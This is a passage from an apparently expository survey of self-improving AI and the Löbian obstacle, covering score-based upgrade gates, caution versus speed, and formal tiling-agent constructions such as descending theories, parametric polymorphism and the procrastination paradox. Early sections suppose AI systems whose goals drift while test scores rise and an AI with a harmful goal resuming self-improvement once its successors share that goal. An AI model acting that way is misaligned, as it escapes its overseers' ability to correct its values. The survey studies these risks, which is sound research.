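Once the designer sets such limits, a perfect gate is possible. Moser and colleagues describe one that considers a fixed number of proposals, waits a fixed time for each, runs each for a fixed number of steps, and accepts the first that scores higher than the current program. It always finishes, never accepts a proposal that doesn't score higher, and finds an improvement if the proposals contain one. The limits can vary, as long as the gate can compute them in advance. The guarantee covers only scores measured within those limits.

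A score that counts only correct answers given within a time limit can rise while the system becomes able to solve fewer tasks. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the first version solves all of them too late, so it scores 0. The second version solves one in time, solves eight too late and gets one wrong. It scores 1, so a gate that requires only a higher score accepts it. If each later version solves one more task in time and fails one more completely, then after five changes the score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks the system can solve has fallen from ten to five.

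Nothing in this example is random, and no candidate refers to the gate, so the survival calculations don't apply. Proof would not help either if the theorem concerned the same score, because the score does rise at every step. A proof protects a system against mistakes in reasoning about its standard, but it cannot correct the standard. The change is a loss only if late answers matter, and in that case an occasional test with a longer time limit will reveal it. Moser and colleagues recommend such tests, but leave open how quickly a system could drift if it learned when they take place.

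### Caution and speed

How much these risks slow self-improvement depends on whether the system takes them into account. Suppose a person whose brain is emulated on a computer tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes while keeping the same values. If they relied on ordinary judgement and kept going, they would probably end up with different values, but if they worked out how much confidence each change required, they would probably stop long before the billionth.

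A cautious system can accept an upgrade it has doubts about if the expected gain outweighs the risk. Suppose it expects to achieve 90% of what is possible without the upgrade and 95% with it, unless the upgrade corrupts its goal, in which case it achieves nothing. It should accept the upgrade only if the risk of corruption is below about 5%. If the risk is higher, it can decline, or wait until more testing has lowered its estimate. In the meantime it can make safer changes, such as adding faster hardware or a separate calculator, some of which will also make it better at judging riskier ones.

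The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want To Self-Improve* that the usual account of self-improvement is too simple. As he describes that account, an AI that gained the ability to improve itself would do so, because better capabilities help with almost any goal. On a Lawfare podcast he said that the danger is somewhat lower than this account implies if AI systems can recognise the risks of self-improvement before they can carry it out. The competence gap is the opposite case, in which they can improve themselves before they can recognise the risks. Even if AI systems recognise the risks first, their caution would protect their own goals, including any that are bad for people. An AI with such a goal might resume improving itself once it had found a way to make its successors share that goal.

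The effects of delay also compound. If each upgrade makes a system 30% more productive, a developer who installs one every month will have a system about 13.8 times as productive after ten months. A developer who spends a second month checking each upgrade will have one about 3.7 times as productive. Christiano describes the resulting worry that careful developers will go slowly while competitors race ahead and let their systems' values change.

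Some forms of caution slow progress much less. Christiano estimates that collecting small changes into packages worth 30% and installing each package as a unit slows progress by less than 25%, because a system waiting for its next package works at no less than 1/1.3, or about 77%, of the speed it would have if it had installed each change immediately. If every equal percentage gain takes the same amount of work, the loss is about 12%. The old version can then examine ten packages thoroughly instead of glancing at thousands of edits. Checks that take longer than the work itself would slow progress more, and a developer with a short lead may not have time for them.

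A careless system can lose its original goal and still improve at full speed, because a changed goal needn't lower its test scores or make it worse at improving its code.

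## Stratified trust: descending theories and parametric polymorphism

Proof can protect an agent's goal through many changes only if the agent can keep approving successors, but the chains of weaker and weaker theories described earlier eventually end. In 2013 Marcello Herreshoff and Benja Fallenstein each designed a chain that never ends, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff included both designs in their paper on tiling agents. Every agent in these chains keeps all of PA, whereas theories that prove their own consistency, such as Dan Willard's, give up part of ordinary arithmetic.

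Both designs stratify trust, meaning an agent relies on proofs made one level away from its own and never on proofs at its own level. The levels are different theories in Herreshoff's design and different values of an unknown number κ in Fallenstein's.

### Herreshoff's infinite descent

Herreshoff started from the upward tower, in which each theory contained the next one's soundness schema and all of them turned out to be inconsistent. He made the soundness axioms conditional. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF". For each number n, the theory Hₙ consists of PA and, for every formula φ(x), the axiom

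ψ(n) → for every x, if Hₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x).

The definition is circular because each theory's axioms mention the next theory. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* gives a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories satisfies such a definition.

An agent with H₀ can check by calculation that the number 0 does not encode a contradiction in ZF. H₀ then proves the whole soundness schema of H₁, so the agent may build a successor with H₁. That successor checks the number 1 and may build an agent with H₂, and so on. If ZF is consistent, every check succeeds and the chain never stops.

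The theories still get weaker. Hₙ proves everything that Hₙ₊₁ proves, because it can verify any proof in Hₙ₊₁ and then apply the soundness axiom. It also proves that Hₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Hₙ₊₁ cannot prove. But the earlier chains ended because each step led to a smaller ordinal. These theories have no ordinal labels, so the sequence can continue forever, with each theory proving less than the one before but still proving every theorem of PA.

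The condition ψ(n) blocks the argument from Löb's theorem that proved the unguarded tower inconsistent. That argument supposes that PA proves every Hₙ inconsistent, in which case each Hₙ proves that Hₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. To reach a contradiction, Hₙ must also prove that Hₙ₊₁ is consistent, which it can do only if ψ(n) holds. PA can check ψ(n) for any given n, but the argument needs it for all n at once, and "ψ(n) for every n" is the statement that ZF is consistent. PA cannot prove that statement, so the argument cannot establish the premise that Löb's theorem requires.

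The renumbering argument fails for a similar reason. Raising every index by one turns ψ(n) into ψ(n + 1), and PA has no general proof that if n does not encode a contradiction in ZF, then n + 1 doesn't either.

### The first false line

If ZF is consistent, so are the theories. Suppose H₀ were inconsistent, and consider the first false line in its proof of 0 = 1. PA's axioms and rules introduce no falsehoods, so this line must be one of the added axioms. A conditional is false only when its condition holds and its conclusion fails, so ψ(0) is true and H₁ proves a false sentence. By the same argument, ψ(1) is true and H₂ proves a false sentence. Continuing in this way, ψ(n) is true for every n, and therefore ZF is consistent.

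ZF can define truth for arithmetic, so it can carry out this reasoning and prove "if H₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". If H₀ were inconsistent, ZF would prove that it is, and would therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, H₀ is consistent too, and so are the other theories, since H₀ proves everything they prove.

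### The price of the condition

Every theory in Herreshoff's sequence proves that ZF is inconsistent. Löb's theorem gives a short proof. Let Z be the sentence "for every n, Hₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves Z.

1. Each Hₙ contains PA, so it proves that Hₙ₊₁ proves ZF inconsistent.
2. If ψ(n) holds, the soundness axiom gives Hₙ the conclusion that ZF is inconsistent.
3. If ψ(n) fails, then n encodes a contradiction in ZF, so ZF is inconsistent.
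4. Hₙ can go through both cases, so Hₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent. This holds for every n, so Z is true.

PA can formalise these steps, so it proves "if PA proves Z, then Z". By Löb's theorem, PA proves Z. PA's theorems are true, so each Hₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent.

An agent with H₀ can examine as many numbers as it likes and never find one that encodes a contradiction in ZF, yet it remains certain that such a number exists. This certainty can affect what it does. Suppose its goal is for a lamp to come on at some time. It can prove in H₀ that a program searching through ZF's proofs for a contradiction will find one, so it may wire the lamp to that program and do nothing more. If ZF is consistent, the lamp never comes on.

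Replacing ZF with another theory only changes which theory the agents wrongly reject. The replacement cannot be PA, because the same argument would then show that each Hₙ proves PA inconsistent, although each Hₙ also proves that Hₙ₊₁, which contains PA, is consistent. The condition has to mention a theory whose consistency the agents' own theories don't prove.

### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein's design uses a single theory, Tκ, for the parent and all its descendants. Its language is that of PA with one new symbol, κ, which stands for some natural number. The theory contains PA and, for every formula φ(x, κ), the axiom

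κ > 0 → for every x, if Tκ proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, κ − 1).

Unlike the soundness schema, this axiom applies only if κ is positive, and a proof of a claim about κ establishes the claim only for κ − 1. If φ doesn't mention κ, the axiom reduces to "if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ". No axiom gives κ a value or states that it is positive. The name parametric polymorphism comes from programming languages, where it describes code that works unchanged for any type of data. Similarly, an agent's proofs in Tκ have to work for any value of κ.

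The theorems of Tκ are true for every value of κ, by induction on κ. If κ = 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so the new axioms hold trivially, and the axioms of PA are true. Suppose the axioms are true when κ = n. The rules preserve truth, so all the theorems are also true when κ = n. When κ = n + 1, each new axiom amounts to "if Tκ proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, n)". This is true, because any theorem φ(x, κ) is true when κ = n. So the axioms are also true when κ = n + 1.

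Tκ is therefore consistent, and all its theorems that don't mention κ are true. Unlike Herreshoff's theories, Tκ does not prove that ZF is inconsistent unless ZF really is inconsistent.

### Three generations

Let Safe(b, k) mean "if the agent does b, nothing goes wrong during the next k steps". In a simple version of the design, every agent follows the rule

*do b only if Tκ ⊢ Safe(b, κ).*

Agent A2 builds A1, which builds A0, and each construction takes one step. Before building A0, A1 reasons as follows. If κ = 0, there are no steps to check. If κ > 0, then A0 will do b only if Tκ proves Safe(b, κ), and the axiom then gives Safe(b, κ − 1). So after A0 acts, the next κ − 1 steps are safe. The construction step is also harmless, which makes κ safe steps in all. A1 has therefore proved Safe(build A0, κ) and may build A0.

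A2 can give the same argument about A1, because A1 follows the same rule with the same theory. Suppose κ is 100, although no agent in the chain knows its value. A2 acts at step 0 and vouches for everything up to step 100, A1 acts at step 1 and vouches up to step 101, and A0 acts at step 2 and vouches up to step 102. A0 therefore vouches for 100 of the steps after its own action, A1 for 99 of them and A2 for 98.

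The chain continues past a hundred generations because each agent vouches for κ steps from its own time, instead of inheriting whatever its predecessor had left. By the thousandth successor, only the distant ancestors' guarantees have run out, and no agent's actions depend on them.

### Two views of κ

Someone outside the chain can conclude that nothing ever goes wrong. If something went wrong at step 5,000, A2's theorem that the first κ steps are safe would be false for κ = 5,000. But the induction shows that every theorem of Tκ is true for every value of κ, so nothing can go wrong at that step or any other.

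The agent cannot prove in Tκ that the next n steps are safe for every n. To conclude this from "the next κ steps are safe", it would have to treat κ as an arbitrary number. Logic allows this only for a symbol about which the theory assumes nothing, and Tκ has infinitely many axioms about κ. An outside observer can reach the conclusion by proving in a stronger theory, such as ZF, that Tκ is sound.

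Adding the axiom κ > 0 wouldn't help. If the new theory also had soundness axioms for its own proofs, it could drop the condition κ > 0 and prove "if this theory proves φ, then φ" for every φ that doesn't mention κ. By Löb's theorem, it would then be inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought it odd for a rational agent to believe in κ, and they presented the construction as a technical result, not as a model of how an agent should think. κ doesn't measure anything in the agent's surroundings, such as the time left before its battery dies, so no observation could be evidence for one value over another. Yet the agent's promise about the future extends exactly κ steps, and a promise for ten steps is much weaker than one for a billion. An agent that assigned probabilities to its beliefs would need probabilities for the possible values of κ, and the theory gives it no way to choose them.

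### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares give an example of what can happen when agents trust their successors too readily. An agent wants a certain button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, in which case it faces the same choice at the next step with the same source code. The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will still get pressed later, so waiting is fine. It can repeat this reasoning at every step and so never press the button.

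The online post *Naturalistic trust among AIs* gives a human analogy. A mathematician claims to have proved a theorem, but her proof relies on her thesis advisor having proved it, the advisor's proof relies on her own advisor's, and so on without end. Infinitely many people have "proved" the theorem, but none of them has an argument for it. The post says that a system like PA accepts results only from weaker systems, so the line of advisors would have to end. That is true of chains that count down through ordinals, but Herreshoff's chain of weaker systems never ends.

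His agents do fall into the paradox. Agent n (for n = 0, 1, 2, …) uses the theory Hₙ and presses the button unless Hₙ proves that some later agent will press it. Hₙ supports the following argument.

1. Either agent n + 1 presses the button, or Hₙ₊₁ proves that some agent after n + 1 will press it.
2. In the second case some agent after n + 1 really will press it, because Hₙ₊₁ is sound.
3. So some agent after n will press the button.

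Hₙ therefore proves that a later agent will press the button, and agent n waits. This is true for every n, so no agent presses it, and every theory in the sequence has proved a false sentence.

The argument doesn't mention ψ, so a better condition wouldn't have prevented this. It applies to any sequence of theories extending PA, each of which proves the next one sound, as long as a program can generate the sequence. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that such theories have only *nonstandard models*. A model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's theorems hold, and a nonstandard model of arithmetic contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus "numbers" larger than all of these.

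The button example shows why every model of these theories must contain such numbers. H₀ proves that some agent presses the button. But for each ordinary number n, H₀ also proves that agent n doesn't press it, because H₀ can check that Hₙ contains the proof that makes agent n wait. These theorems can all be true only if the agent that presses the button has a number larger than every ordinary number. In such a model, the button is eventually pressed, but not after any ordinary number of steps.

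An agent that reasons in ZFC presses the button. Line 2 requires the soundness schema of the successor's theory, which ZFC cannot prove if the successor also uses ZFC. The agent therefore has no proof that waiting is acceptable and takes its default action, which in this example is to press. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and they say that any good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

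Parametric polymorphism passes this test. An agent with Tκ can use line 2 only under the assumption that κ > 0, so it proves only "if κ > 0, the button gets pressed", which is not enough to justify waiting. More generally, any theorem of Tκ that the button will be pressed is true, so an agent that waits because it has proved one is right to wait.

### Trusting successors to prevent harm

Some sequences avoid the paradox because each theory proves less about the next. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, replaces Herreshoff's soundness axioms with a statement of consistency. The theory Fₙ is PA plus the single axiom

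ψ(n) → Fₙ₊₁ is consistent,

where ψ(n) now says that n does not encode a contradiction in ZFC. As before, Fₙ can check ψ(n) by calculation and so prove that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent.

To show that F₀ is consistent, work in ZFC and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that encodes a contradiction. PA proves that ψ(n) is false, so the axiom of Fₙ is vacuous and Fₙ proves exactly what PA proves. Fₙ₋₁ is then equivalent to PA plus "PA is consistent", Fₙ₋₂ to that theory plus a statement of its consistency, and so on up to F₀ after finitely many steps. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, F₀ is consistent, or equivalently that if F₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. As with H₀, Gödel's theorem then implies that F₀ is consistent if ZFC is.

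If a later theory were inconsistent, the theory before it would prove both that the later theory is consistent and that it is inconsistent. So all of them are consistent, and every Fₙ's axiom is true. Unlike Herreshoff's theories, these prove nothing false. Fallenstein adds that the condition can concern contradictions in F₀ itself instead of mentioning set theory. The theories are then consistent if finitely repeated consistency statements over PA are consistent.

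If a theory is consistent, any sentence it proves of the form "every number has property P", with P mechanically checkable, is true. An agent with Fₙ can therefore approve a successor with Fₙ₊₁ if its goal has this form. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world", which one can write as "for every time t, the world has not been destroyed before t". This works if a finite calculation could settle what happens before t.

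The theories also stop getting much weaker. Logicians measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, which for PA is ε₀. The ordinals of F₀, F₁, F₂, … never increase, and since ordinals cannot decrease forever, they stay the same from some point on. Each Fₙ still proves the consistency of Fₙ₊₁, which Fₙ₊₁ itself doesn't prove, but an agent far enough along the sequence can have endless successors of equal strength by this measure. Fallenstein conjectured that all the theories have the same ordinal as PA, but hadn't had time to check.

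The drawback is that an agent with Fₙ cannot trust its successor about a button that may be pressed at any time. "The button gets pressed at some time" is an existential statement, not a universal one, so the consistency of Fₙ₊₁ doesn't guarantee that it is true.

Giving the button a deadline removes the problem. A finite calculation can settle whether someone presses it before step 1,000, so the agent can trust its successor's proofs on this question. A deadline also rules out the paradox, because the last agent before it can't leave the button to anyone else. The paradox still matters, though, because an agent whose goal has no deadline cannot add one without changing the goal, and a long enough chain of postponements does harm even if it eventually ends.

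Fallenstein and Soares show that discounting can serve the same purpose as a deadline. Their agent earns between 0 and 1 unit of utility at each step and gives later steps less weight, so that the weights have a finite sum. It tries to prove that action a earns at least as much total weighted utility as its default. This claim compares two infinite sums, but it is equivalent to saying that, for all T and T′, what a earns in its first T steps, plus the most it could still earn afterwards, is at least what the default earns in its first T′ steps. If a program can compute the utilities and weights as fractions, each case is a finite calculation, and the claim has the form "every number has property P". Such an agent can therefore justify an endless series of rewrites.

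A discounting agent also has no reason to put off pressing the button. Suppose successive steps have weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and the agent earns 1 unit at every step from the moment someone presses the button. Pressing at once is worth 2, and pressing one step later is worth 1. An agent with a sound theory will never prove that waiting is at least as good.

### How much trust a sound sequence allows

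Sequences stronger than Fallenstein's are possible. In *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with the result that a program can generate a sequence of sound theories, each proving the next consistent. They also present Albert Visser's sequence, which, like Herreshoff's, has a condition about contradictions in ZF. Each of Visser's theories proves every instance of the soundness schema for the next, but each also proves something false.

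Theories that are *1-consistent* fall between these cases. A theory is 1-consistent if it proves no false sentence of the form "some number has property P", where P is mechanically checkable. A program can generate a sequence of 1-consistent theories in which each theory proves that the next is 1-consistent.

This is enough for a version of the button without a deadline. Suppose each agent searches for a limited time for a proof that a later agent will press the button, and presses it itself if it finds none. Running an agent then shows whether it presses, so "some later agent presses the button" is a sentence of the right form. If an agent waits because it has proved this sentence, the sentence is true, so some later agent fails to find such a proof in time and presses the button.

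The limit comes one stage higher, with *2-consistent* theories, which also prove no false sentence of the form "there is an x such that every y has property P". Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh showed that no program can generate a sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. The button example shows why. If the agents search for proofs without a time limit, an agent presses only if no proof exists. "Some agent presses the button" then means "there is an agent such that every proof fails to show that a later agent will press", which has the form that 2-consistency covers. The argument that misled Herreshoff's agents therefore applies, and the theories prove something false.

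Łełyk and Walsh mainly study sequences of theories that no program can generate, where the answer depends on how one describes the sequence in arithmetic. Agents that build one another cannot use such a sequence without outside information, because running the first agent would generate all the later theories.

### Endless approval and actual machines

The argument that self-improvement must stop after finitely many steps fails for these agents, even though they require a proof before every change. It assumes that a successor's axioms are at least as strong as its parent's, which isn't true of the descending theories. It also assumes that a parent must prove its successor's whole soundness schema, but a parent with Tκ needs only a guarantee for κ steps. Löb's theorem thus allows a proof-based agent to approve successors forever without giving up PA.

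But none of these chains gains axioms over time, since the descending theories lose some theorems at each step and Tκ never changes. An agent that wants stronger mathematics than its parent's needs another method. Whoever builds the first agent must also accept something that its theory can't prove, such as the consistency of ZFC or the truth of Tκ for every value of κ. Łełyk and Walsh state a theorem that makes this precise for the descending case. If a program generates a sequence of consistent theories extending PA, then PA cannot prove that each theory in the sequence proves the next consistent.

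A real agent would also face a difficulty unrelated to Löb's theorem. The proofs concern an agent that can state its goal as a sentence of arithmetic and calculate in principle what will happen by any given time. To use Fallenstein's sequence, a real agent would need a formula that correctly distinguishes a destroyed world from an intact one. None of the constructions helps write that formula, and agents with a wrong one could keep approving successors forever, each with a valid proof.

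## Changing the logic or the rule of approval

Parametric polymorphism and the descending theories keep ordinary arithmetic and the rule that an agent must have a proof before it acts. Other designs change the arithmetic, the notion of proof or the rule. In each case the parent needs a general licence, meaning advance permission to let its successor act on any proof the successor finds.

### Limits on proof length

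No real successor can search for proofs forever, so suppose A0 acts only on proofs of at most n symbols. A1 needs only a bounded form of the soundness schema: for every b, if T proves Safe(b) in at most n symbols, then Safe(b) is true. For any fixed n, T can prove this by listing every string of n symbols or fewer and checking each one that is a proof. But A1 would have to examine every proof A0 could use, which violates the Vingean principle. The list would also be impractically long, since an alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10¹³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 symbols.

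PA has a much shorter method. It cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity, and a proof of n symbols contains no formula longer than n symbols. So for a given n, PA can prove that the axioms in such a proof are true, that the inference rules preserve truth, and that the last line is therefore true. This argument covers all such proofs at once, without checking them individually.

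Pavel Pudlák studied the length of such arguments in 1986. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. According to *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026), Pudlák's results show that PA and ZF, with suitably presented axioms, can each prove their own Con(n) with proofs of length at most polynomial in n. Pudlák also found a lower bound of nᵋ for some fixed ε > 0, as Harvey Friedman had before him.

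The lower bound comes from a finite version of Gödel's argument. Let E be the sentence "E has no proof in T of at most m symbols". If E had such a proof, T could also prove that the proof exists, which refutes E, so T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, every proof of E has more than m symbols. But T has a short proof that E follows from Con(mᶜ) for some fixed c, because a proof of E of at most m symbols would lead to a contradiction in at most mᶜ symbols. A proof of Con(mᶜ) therefore can't be much shorter than m symbols, because combining the two proofs would then prove E in at most m symbols.

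Löb's theorem thus does not stop a parent from approving a successor with finite resources, but it makes the proof longer. The approval is general, since the proof covers everything the successor will be able to act on. But the limit must also cover the proofs by which the successor approves successors of its own. If the proof for a limit of n took n² symbols, a parent with a limit of a trillion symbols could approve a successor with a limit of a million, which could approve one with a limit of a thousand. This would be another countdown, with the limit shrinking in each generation. It would not occur if the proof for a limit of n took fewer than n symbols, which the lower bound does not rule out.

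A parent also can't save effort by using one proof for all limits on proof length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources. In outline, if T proves in a single proof that, for every k, a proof of φ(k) with at most k symbols guarantees φ(k), then T proves φ(k) for all large enough k, whether or not an agent should believe φ(k).

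### Consistency as a series of statements

PA can prove of each number separately that it does not code a contradiction. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, the logician Sergei Artemov (2024) argues that this amounts to PA proving its own consistency if there is also a proof that some operation always produces these separate proofs. He attributes to David Hilbert the view that a theory's consistency is an infinite series of statements, one for each derivation, that the derivation contains no contradiction. Artemov calls the operation, together with the proof that it always works, a selector proof of the series.

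Artemov's operation takes a derivation d in PA, finds the complexity of its most complex formula, defines truth up to that complexity, and proves that every line of d is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, it isn't one of the lines. PA can prove that this works for every d. It still can't prove Gödel's formula, "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1", but Artemov thinks this formula is too strong. In a nonstandard model, "no number" also covers numbers larger than every ordinary number, and these don't code real derivations. On his account, Gödel's theorem rules out only *compact* proofs, in which all the separate proofs use the same finite set of PA's axioms. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), Artemov adds that the result removes "perceived logical barriers" to AI that verifies itself.

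Other logicians objected when Artemov presented an earlier version on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, thought results of this kind had been known for a long time, and compared the argument to one by Michael Detlefsen that had not convinced him. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, took the proposal to be that T is consistent if, for every n, T proves that n does not code a contradiction, and doubted that this was of much interest. Artemov (2019) replied that he had rejected that definition himself.

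The definition Heck described is too easy to satisfy. Weaver's argument about general statements already meets it, together with the fact that an inconsistent theory proves everything. A weak theory of arithmetic can prove that this trick works, whether or not T is consistent. Artemov excludes the trick by requiring a genuine mathematical argument behind the operation, noting that logicians already make a similar judgement when they refuse to count Rosser's formula as a statement of consistency. That seems a fair reply about what consistency means, but it doesn't strengthen the formal result. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) shows that, for a mechanically checkable property, T has a selector proof exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then every number has the property". When the property is "does not code a contradiction in T", T only has to prove that if T is consistent,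 T is consistent.

The parent in the register example gains nothing from a selector proof. To build A0, A1 must prove one sentence, Safe(build A0), that covers all of A0's future proofs, and proving each sentence in a series doesn't prove that one. If the rule were changed to accept a series, it would rest entirely on the designer's trust in T, because the trick gives a series for every theory, sound or not. So Artemov may be right about Hilbert's programme without removing the obstacle. He closed the *Provability of Consistency* thread by suggesting that the series suits the analysis of Hilbert's programme and Gödel's formula suits virtually all other tasks in proof theory.

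Gadsby's theorem also limits how far a series can extend trust to stronger theories. PA has selector proofs of consistency for infinitely many true theories stronger than itself, but not for PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent".

### Arithmetic without a guarantee of products

Dan Willard's theories prove the single sentence that states their own consistency. They take subtraction and division as basic operations and treat multiplication as a relation between three numbers, so they can confirm that 2 × 6 = 12 by dividing 12 by 6. But they can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

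This omission blocks Gödel's argument, which needs very large numbers. When one proof describes another, its code grows quickly, and a theory has to prove that such codes exist. Squaring 2 ten times gives a number with 309 digits, whereas doubling it ten times gives only 2,048. A theory that can't prove that products always exist can't carry out the diagonal lemma for its own proofs, which is the first step in proving Löb's theorem. Willard can therefore add the theory's own consistency as an axiom, and a proof in ordinary arithmetic shows that the result is consistent if ordinary arithmetic is. One can also add any true sentence of the form "every number has property P", where P is mechanically checkable, including "PA is consistent". These theories can therefore prove very strong theorems despite their weak arithmetic.

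They suit an agent less well. An agent that used them could write 2 and 6 in the registers, but it couldn't prove that a multiplication program gives an answer for every input, so it might have to reject ordinary software.

The consistency axiom also does not give a parent a general licence to approve successors. As with Fallenstein's sequence, consistency could at most guarantee that universal claims are true, and even that guarantee is harder to obtain here. It requires deriving a contradiction by combining a proof of a false claim with a calculation that refutes it. Willard's theories have no direct way to combine two proofs, because they use the tableau method, which breaks a sentence's negation into parts until each branch contradicts itself. A parent with such a theory knows that its successor will never prove a contradiction, but may be unable to conclude that the successor's acts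 are safe.

### Assertible instead of true

Weaver keeps all of PA and adds a predicate Assert, where Assert(φ) means that φ has a perfect rational justification. The axioms include *capture*, φ → Assert(φ), on the ground that anyone who has a proof of φ can recognise it as one. They don't include the converse, Assert(φ) → φ. Weaver thinks the converse is suspect because accepting it means accepting that every justification is sound, including those that rely on the converse itself. For a similar reason, he doesn't assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

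The sentence L, "L is not assertible", shows why he leaves out the converse. If L holds, capture implies that L is assertible, which contradicts L. So L is false. With the converse, L would be true if it were assertible, but it is false, so it isn't assertible. That is what L says, so L would be both true and false. Without the converse, the argument shows only that L is false.

Weaver's last axiom says that all the other axioms are assertible. Call the whole theory W. W proves the single sentence *every theorem of W is assertible* by induction on the lines of a proof, since the axioms are assertible and the rule of inference leads from assertible sentences to assertible ones. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because W proves "if W proves φ, then φ is assertible" and not "if W proves φ, then φ". Weaver also shows that if the underlying arithmetical theory is sound, W never proves a false sentence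 of arithmetic, or that such a sentence is assertible, or that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on. Consistency alone isn't enough for this, because if the underlying theory is PA plus "PA is inconsistent", W proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

Weaver changes the rule of action so that whenever φ permits an action, Assert(φ) permits it too. The new rule works in cases where his earlier amendment about provability failed. If a machine M has proved "A, or W proves A", each half implies that A is assertible, so M may act. If M has proved that W proves every instance of a general statement, then every instance is assertible, and one of the axioms makes the general statement assertible as well. M may therefore act on any theorem that an assistant reports.

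A successor that acts on its own is harder to approve. Let G be the sentence that the goal is achieved, and suppose the successor, M2, acts only when it has proved that its act makes G assertible. Before building M2, its parent, M1, can show only that it is assertible that G is assertible, which adds a layer of assertibility. Each parent must therefore accept one more layer than its successor does.

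Weaver does this by adding an infinite list of constants, κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. M1 may act if it proves that its act makes G assertible to κ₁ layers, M2 needs κ₂ layers, and each later machine uses the next constant. M1 can prove that M2 will act only on a proof that its act makes G assertible to κ₂ layers, and that whatever W proves is assertible. Together these give κ₂ + 1 layers, which is κ₁, so M1 may build M2. M2 can approve M3 in the same way, and so on without end.

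No ordinary numbers satisfy all these axioms, because ordinary numbers can't decrease forever. But ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite set of the axioms, so the whole system is consistent if W's base is. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number. He admits that this is nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as posed, has a standard solution.

The licence gives a weaker guarantee. Weaver's theorem rules out false arithmetical sentences that are assertible to any particular finite number of layers, but κ₁ has to be larger than every finite number, so the theorem does not cover it. The licence can also bring back the procrastination paradox. Suppose each agent would rather build a successor than press the button. Each agent can prove that its successor will do something permitted, because pressing the button is always permitted. Each agent is therefore licensed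 to build the next, and none of them presses the button.

### Belief without introspection

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) examines logics of knowledge and belief for the same weakness. In standard logics of belief, an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ. This axiom, *positive introspection*, is the counterpart of D3, and the other derivability conditions have counterparts too. If the agent can reason about self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem follows for its beliefs. Standard logics also include the axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. The agent believes this axiom about itself, so by Löb's theorem it believes a contradiction.

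Ahrenbach therefore replaces positive introspection for belief with a weaker axiom, Reasonable Belief, which says that an agent believes φ only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows φ. A still weaker alternative, Supported Belief, requires only that its knowledge not rule this out. Without positive introspection, an agent can hold a belief without believing that it holds it. Ahrenbach considers this more realistic for people, who often can't say exactly what they believe.

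Ahrenbach keeps two other axioms for knowledge. Whatever the agent knows is true, and the agent knows every theorem of the logic. These are enough for a contradiction if the logic contains the sentence "I do not know this sentence". If the agent knew the sentence, it would be true, and so the agent wouldn't know it. The agent therefore doesn't know it. But that is what the sentence says, so the logic has proved the sentence, and the agent must know it after all. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a paradox of this kind in 1960. Removing positive introspection doesn't help, because the paradox doesn't use it. Ahrenbach insists that a logic for humanlike agents must allow self-referential sentences, but the models he uses to show that his logics are consistent don't contain this one.

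Even a repaired version would be of little use to the agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model. Their beliefs are the theorems of T, and if T contains PA, the counterpart of positive introspection is a provable fact about T, so a designer can't leave it out. The logic also has no axiom for inferring "b is safe" from "the successor believes that b is safe". It has such an axiom for knowledge, but the parent would first have to establish that the successor's conclusions are knowledge, which again requires the soundness schema.

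### Löb's theorem as a means of cooperation

Löb's theorem can also work in an agent's favour. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code. Each cooperates if PA proves that the other does. Let C be the sentence "both cooperate". If PA proves C, then each program finds the proof it needs, so C is true. This reasoning can be formalised in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves C, then C". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves C, and both programs cooperate. Critch's bounded version of the theorem gives the same result for programs with limited resources.

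*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a LessWrong post by cousin_it, applies this method to successors. A program X is asked either whether it would like chocolate, which stands in for safe behaviour, or whether it accepts as its successor a program Y whose code it can read. X is a *winner* if it says yes to chocolate, every successor it accepts says yes, every successor they accept says yes, and so on. Otherwise X is a *loser*. The programs can find out whether PA proves any given sentence.

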